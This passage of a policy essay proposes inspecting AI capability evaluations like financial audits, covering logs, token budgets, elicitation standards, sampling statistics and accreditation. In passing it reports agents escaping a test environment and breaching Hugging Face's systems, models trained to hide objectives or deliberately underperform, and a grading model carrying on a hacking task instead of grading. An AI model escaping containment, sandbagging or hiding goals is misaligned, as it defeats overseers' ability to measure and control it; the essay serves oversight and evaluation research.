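| A documentation standard that a stranger can follow | Britain's first independent inspectors found too little evidence in many files and had to rely on what auditors told them | Brundage and colleagues |
| A full register of evaluations, from which the inspector draws | Firms cannot influence which audits the PCAOB picks | Inference, though Raji and colleagues want a registry of finished reports |
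| Records sealed when the evaluator signs | KPMG staff reworked files that were still open | Inference |
| An agreed test of sufficient work | Auditors and inspectors dispute how much work was enough, even with settled standards | Brundage and colleagues |
| Competent, independent inspectors with full access | Peer reviewers reportedly never gave a major firm an adverse report | Both groups |
| Severity grades and a right of reply | A slight shortfall counts the same in Part I.A as an almost empty file | Reply: Brundage and colleagues; grades: inference |
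| Partly random selection | Auditors moved hours towards the areas they expected inspectors to read | Inference |
| Publication, with time to fix problems | Clients of foreign auditors borrowed more only after the PCAOB published its reports | Raji and colleagues |

### Opening an evaluator's file

Suppose the evaluator in the earlier hacking example gives a new model ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks. Every attempt has a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. These numbers match a real test in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Under the pass mark set in advance, one success on any of the five hardest tasks counts as dangerous. The model completes none of them in 50 attempts, and the evaluator reports "no dangerous capability".

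An inspector first has to know that an evaluation's file exists. Listed companies publish their audit opinions, so anyone can compile a list of their audits. Nobody keeps such a list of AI evaluations, and an evaluator could quietly drop one that went badly. Evaluators would therefore need to enter each evaluation in a register when they agree to do it, before anybody knows the result.

The equivalent of the PCAOB's experienced outside auditor would be somebody who has tested AI agents but never worked with this evaluator or developer. The closest thing to a documentation standard for such a reader is *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments. It advises outside evaluators to keep full logs and to label each run as debugging, development or final. It also advises them to record the settings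 they tried and discarded, and to tune their prompts on different tasks from those they report. Tests of agents are outside the guidance's formal scope, but many of its practices apply to them.

When runs are labelled, the inspector can check whether the numbers add up. The invented log contains 431 runs, but the evaluator reported 400. Of the other 31, 25 are labelled as debugging runs and six have no label. Those six were trial attempts at one of the five hardest tasks, each with 20 million tokens. In two of them, the model finished five of the task's six steps. The evaluator explains that it set the six aside because they exceeded the planned budget, but nobody recorded that reason at the time. Like the forecast in the bank's audit file, these runs contradict the conclusion on a significant matter.

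The inspector also has to trust that nobody has changed the log. Software can turn a log of any size into a short digital fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered a single character. The evaluator could send that fingerprint to the inspectorate on the day it signs, without revealing anything hazardous. Evaluation software records runs as they happen, so evaluators would hardly need the 14 days that audit teams get. A fingerprint taken at signing would not reveal runs deleted earlier, so the software would also have to number every run and send fingerprints during the test.

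The inspector then looks at how the 50 deciding attempts ended:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The model reached the token limit while still making progress | 27 |
| The model refused, or stopped partway because the task seemed too dangerous | 13 |
| The practice network failed | 2 |
| The model made a full attempt and failed | 8 |

The evaluator counted all 50 attempts as failures. Fifty failures put the upper limit on the model's chance of success at about 6 per cent per attempt, by the calculation used earlier for 20 failures. Counting only the eight full attempts raises the limit to 31 per cent. At 6 per cent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so even 50 real failures would not be very reassuring. At 31 per cent, the attacker's chance would be 98 per cent.

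To check this much, the inspector needs the tasks, the transcripts and ideally the model. Some of this material could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers show the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An inspectorate could use the same arrangement if the law gave it the right to enter.

Without such a right, outsiders may get very little. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from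 their report. On those terms, an inspector could have asked about the six unlabelled runs only if somebody had thought of the question in advance.

Inspectors also need funding that doesn't depend on the people they inspect. In a two-year randomised trial cited by Raji and colleagues, environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firm they audited. A levy on AI developers, like the one on listed companies that pays for the PCAOB, would give inspectors a similar common fund.

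### How much elicitation is enough

The hardest question, raised by the 27 attempts that hit the token limit, is when an evaluator can stop trying. Evaluators have no agreed rule for this, whereas an auditor who tests invoices can work out a sample size from materiality and the confidence required, and auditing standards settle much of the rest.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of the token limit in *More compute, more capability*. For about 8 per cent of its narrow hacking tasks, models succeeded only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length of the longest task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14. AISI had used 2.5 million in its earlier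 estimates, so the invented evaluator's choice was defensible.

Raising the limit until the score stops rising works only for some tests. On HealthBench, a health benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. But AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau when seven models attacked two practice networks. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computing budget grew by a given factor. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, each gain costs ten times as much as the last, and the evaluator will run out of money before finding the model's limit. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", but has not yet settled on a standard.

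Statistics can help with the narrower question of how many times to repeat the same attempt. The software described in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) ends a test once it has estimated the success rate precisely enough. To avoid missing rare successes, it requires five times the usual precision when the estimated rate is below 1 per cent. If no attempt succeeds, the uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the evaluator would need about five times as many.

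More attempts don't make up for poor tools or prompts, however. A thousand attempts without a network scanner may reveal less than ten with one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, elicitation affected results much more than the model version did.

A better approach may be to start from the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they justify their elicitation as matching what attackers would do. One developer scored 50 per cent on this point because it listed sensible methods but did not connect them to any attacker's likely efforts. An evaluators' standard could turn this into something like materiality, based on how much effort the relevant attacker could put in rather than on what size of error matters.

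Suppose an evaluator's conclusion is meant to cover criminals with $5,000 to spend, and a million tokens costs $2. Ten attempts at each of the five hardest tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would use 2.5 billion tokens and cost the full $5,000. If each attempt used only 2.5 million tokens, the total would be $250, and the test would represent an attacker with a twentieth of the stated budget. An inspector could establish this without knowing the true limit of the model's abilities.

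Somebody would still have to decide which attackers matter, and evaluators would argue about that instead of about tokens. The answer would also go out of date, because $5,000 buys more computing as prices fall. But governments already have to judge what criminals and hostile states can do, so this dispute seems more manageable than one about a limit nobody can find.

An evaluator could also claim less. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability result as a lower bound, to be published with the elicitation conditions. The invented evaluator could truthfully have reported that the model, with its safeguards on, completed none of the five tasks within 2.5 million tokens per attempt. But a government deciding whether a model is safe to release also needs to know what more determined attackers could do with it. If evaluators could always narrow a conclusion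 until the file supported it, their reports would be accurate but not much use.

### A finding that would stand

Suppose the inspector's draft finding is that the evaluator should have allowed 50 million tokens. If the evaluator replies that no standard requires this and that AISI itself had used 2.5 million, the inspector should withdraw the finding.

The inspector then drafts a finding about the evaluator's own conclusion. The evaluator replies that refusals are part of how the model behaves, and that it kept to the pass mark it had set in advance. Neither point rescues the conclusion. The evaluator had reported on what the model could do, and an attacker may find a way around refusals. Setting the pass mark early stops an evaluator from moving it later, but it doesn't turn an interrupted attempt into a failed one. The final finding might read:

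> When it signed, the evaluator lacked sufficient evidence that the model could not complete these tasks. Refusals, faults and the token limit ended 42 of the 50 attempts that decided the result. In two trial runs, the model came within one step of success, and the evaluator recorded no reason for disregarding those runs.

This finding would stand without a general standard for how much elicitation is enough, because it compares the conclusion with the evaluator's own records. Inspectors could make such findings now and leave disputes about elicitation budgets until a standard exists.

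The severity grade should determine what the evaluator has to do next. The invented evaluator would get the worst grade and have to retest the model or withdraw the conclusion. Without the two trial runs, the problem would be mainly an overstated conclusion, and rewording it might be enough. If the only fault were six missing labels, the evaluator would just have to improve its records. Brundage and colleagues would let an audited developer correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, with arbitration if the two sides can't agree. An evaluator facing an inspector should have similar rights.

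Raji and colleagues point out that American audit firms get 12 months to fix some problems in private. The same period would suit criticisms of an evaluator's general procedures, but it would be far too long for a wrong conclusion about a particular model, which millions of people might be using by then. The inspectorate should publish its finding that a conclusion was wrong as soon as it has considered the evaluator's reply, leaving out hazardous details.

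### Why a dozen evaluations cannot support a deficiency rate

Suppose the new register lists 12 evaluations a year, and inspectors read every file and find serious deficiencies in three. The deficiency rate for that year's work is exactly 25 per cent, but that figure is too imprecise to be much use as an estimate of how often evaluators do inadequate work in general. The formula that gave an interval of 4 to 19 per cent for PwC gives 9 to 53 per cent here.

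Comparing years would be just as hard. If inspectors reviewed 12 evaluations a year and evaluators improved enough to halve the chance of a deficiency, from 40 per cent to 20, inspectors would still have a 19 per cent chance of faulting at least as many evaluations in the second year as in the first. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, they would need about 80 evaluations from before it and 80 from after, or nearly seven years of each. If four evaluators did three of the 12 evaluations each, an evaluator's deficiency rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent.

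An inspectorate this small should therefore publish individual findings rather than rank evaluators by a rate. It could also open every file, so random selection would matter mainly for choosing what to read within each one. In the invented case, inspectors might read all 50 deciding transcripts and a random 100 of the other 350. If 20 of those 100 contained a fault the evaluator had missed, the rate for the 350 would probably be between 13 and 29 per cent. That range is precise enough to be useful, but it applies only to this test, because all the runs used the same tools and prompts.

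### What could stand in for restatements

Inspectors would also need evidence that their grades are related to whether evaluators' conclusions are correct. Restatements are a flawed check on audit inspections, but AI evaluations have no restatements. The nearest equivalent is a later discovery that contradicts an evaluator's conclusion. For example, if another evaluator gives the same model 50 million tokens and it completes one of the hardest tasks, the original conclusion that it couldn't was wrong.

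AI evaluators have an advantage over auditors because a developer can keep an old model and let somebody test it again. But a failure to find a capability doesn't prove the evaluator was careless if finding it took tools invented afterwards. The second evaluator should start with the tools available for the first test, then try newer ones. Inspectors should also choose at random which models to retest, including some whose files passed inspection. Otherwise they would mostly learn about the models that already looked suspicious.

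Researchers can test evaluators without waiting for later discoveries by training a model to have a particular skill or goal and to hide it, then checking whether the evaluators find it. In one such "auditing game", cited by Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with ordinary user access did not. AISI ran a game in 2025 to compare ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform.

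Goyal and colleagues studied what auditors need by using cases with known answers. They trained 3,150 small models and varied how many queries an auditing program could make, how large the program was, and how much of each model's internal workings it could see. The number of queries and the program's size mattered most for estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to internal workings was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input. An inspector should therefore ask whether the access in each file suited the question, rather than expect the same access in every file.

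A planted skill could also test the inspectors. Inspectors would give several evaluators the same model, grade the resulting files, and check whether the evaluators with better grades had found the skill more often. Some of the models should have no hidden skill, because an evaluator that called every model dangerous would otherwise appear to find every planted skill. However, evaluators who recognise the exercise may try harder than usual, as audit teams did when they expected a review, and a planted skill may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged in ordinary training.

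Finally, two inspectors could grade the same file without knowing each other's result. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether AI auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor with equal access repeat some audits.

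Small numbers are a problem here too. Suppose two inspectors each fault four of 12 files and agree on ten. They would be expected to agree on 56 per cent by chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.6. If they agreed on only eight, kappa would be 0.25, so a difference of two files can turn a decent result into a poor one. Ten inspectors grading the same 12 files would give 45 pairs of inspectors to compare, which would make the result less dependent on any one inspector. But inspectors can agree and all be wrong, so models with planted skills would be the better test.

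### AI systems that read every transcript

Audit inspectors read only part of a file, so auditors can guess which parts will be read and polish those. An AI system could read all 400 transcripts. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, researchers looking into unexpectedly low hacking scores first searched the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". They found only a few refusals, because models word their refusals in many ways. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. In early trials, the language model sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the transcript.

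Suppose 60 of the 400 invented transcripts contain a refusal. An AI reader that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would flag 71. An inspector could find the 17 false alarms by reading those 71. The six refusals the AI reader missed are among the other 329 transcripts, so the inspector has to read a sample of those too. The researchers recommend this, and would ideally have people label the sample without seeing the AI reader's answers.

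AI readers may also favour text from models similar to themselves. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes that auditors disclose whether they depend on the same underlying system as the organisation they audit. For the same reason, inspectors should not rely on a model, or one closely related to it, to read that model's transcripts.

Evaluators could run the same AI reader before they sign. This might help them find faults, as it would have in the invented case. But they might only learn how to get files past it, so inspectors should keep some of their questions secret and change them often.

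### Accrediting evaluators instead

Accreditation is an alternative to inspecting files. An outside body checks an evaluator's staff, methods and independence, then certifies it to do the work. This suits a field with few evaluations, because it doesn't depend on reviewing many files.

Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licences because demand for AI auditors is likely to grow and licensing tends to reduce supply. They also cite several studies in which changing the licensing requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on quality. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body as well as accreditation with several tiers and specialist certificates in subjects such as biosecurity.

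Parts of such a system exist. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is an international standard on who may certify a company's arrangements for managing AI. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, it covers auditors' impartiality but not the strength of their evidence. An accreditor would also have little settled practice to test applicants against. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published audits of how AI systems fit together and found that most had no external, independent auditor and more than 66 per cent were only concepts or proposals.

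The main weakness of accreditation is that good organisations sometimes do bad work. The invented evaluator had skilled staff and excellent logging software, and would probably have been accredited. An accreditor would not have noticed the 42 interrupted attempts without opening the file.

The two approaches work better together. An evaluator could earn accreditation partly by finding planted skills, and keep it only if inspectors could read its files. There is a precedent in food safety, where, as Raji and colleagues note, the US Food and Drug Administration may withdraw accreditation from an auditor that refuses the agency access to records.

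### Frozen methods, paperwork, cost and capture

Raji et al. and Brundage et al. themselves raise most of the objections to oversight. One is that standards take years to update while AI changes within months. A rule that every attempt must have 2.5 million tokens would soon be obsolete, and evaluators would aim for exactly that number. Documentation rules carry less risk because they specify what a record must show and let evaluators choose the tests. The elicitation standard is most likely to fall out of date, so it would need revising several times a year.

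Another objection is that inspection produces paperwork. More audit inspectors saw extra documentation than extra testing, and Raji and colleagues cite research in which overly detailed accounting standards encouraged a "compliance mentality". Evaluators have one advantage over auditors, because software can log every run for them. But they often discover surprising behaviour by trying things out, and would do this less if they had to justify every experiment. A sensible rule would require written reasons only for experiments that the conclusion relies on or that contradict it.

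Inspectors need not cost much. If two of them spent four weeks on each of 12 files a year, they would work 96 person-weeks, or about two full-time posts. Better evaluations would cost more. In the earlier example, the larger token limit multiplied the computing bill by 20. Small non-profit evaluators might stop doing evaluations, which would leave developers with fewer outside evaluators to choose from. If a standard requires more computing, developers or governments should pay for it.

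The most serious objection is that the AI industry could capture the inspectors. Few people understand these tests, many who do own shares in AI companies, and an inspector may hope to work for such a company later. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit. They would also reserve a significant share of the oversight board's seats for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and let several governments appoint and remove members. Sharing that power would make it harder for one government to replace a board, as the SEC did at the PCAOB, but it could also make the board slow to agree. Publishing each finding alongside the evaluator's reply would let outsiders judge whether the inspectors had been too lenient.
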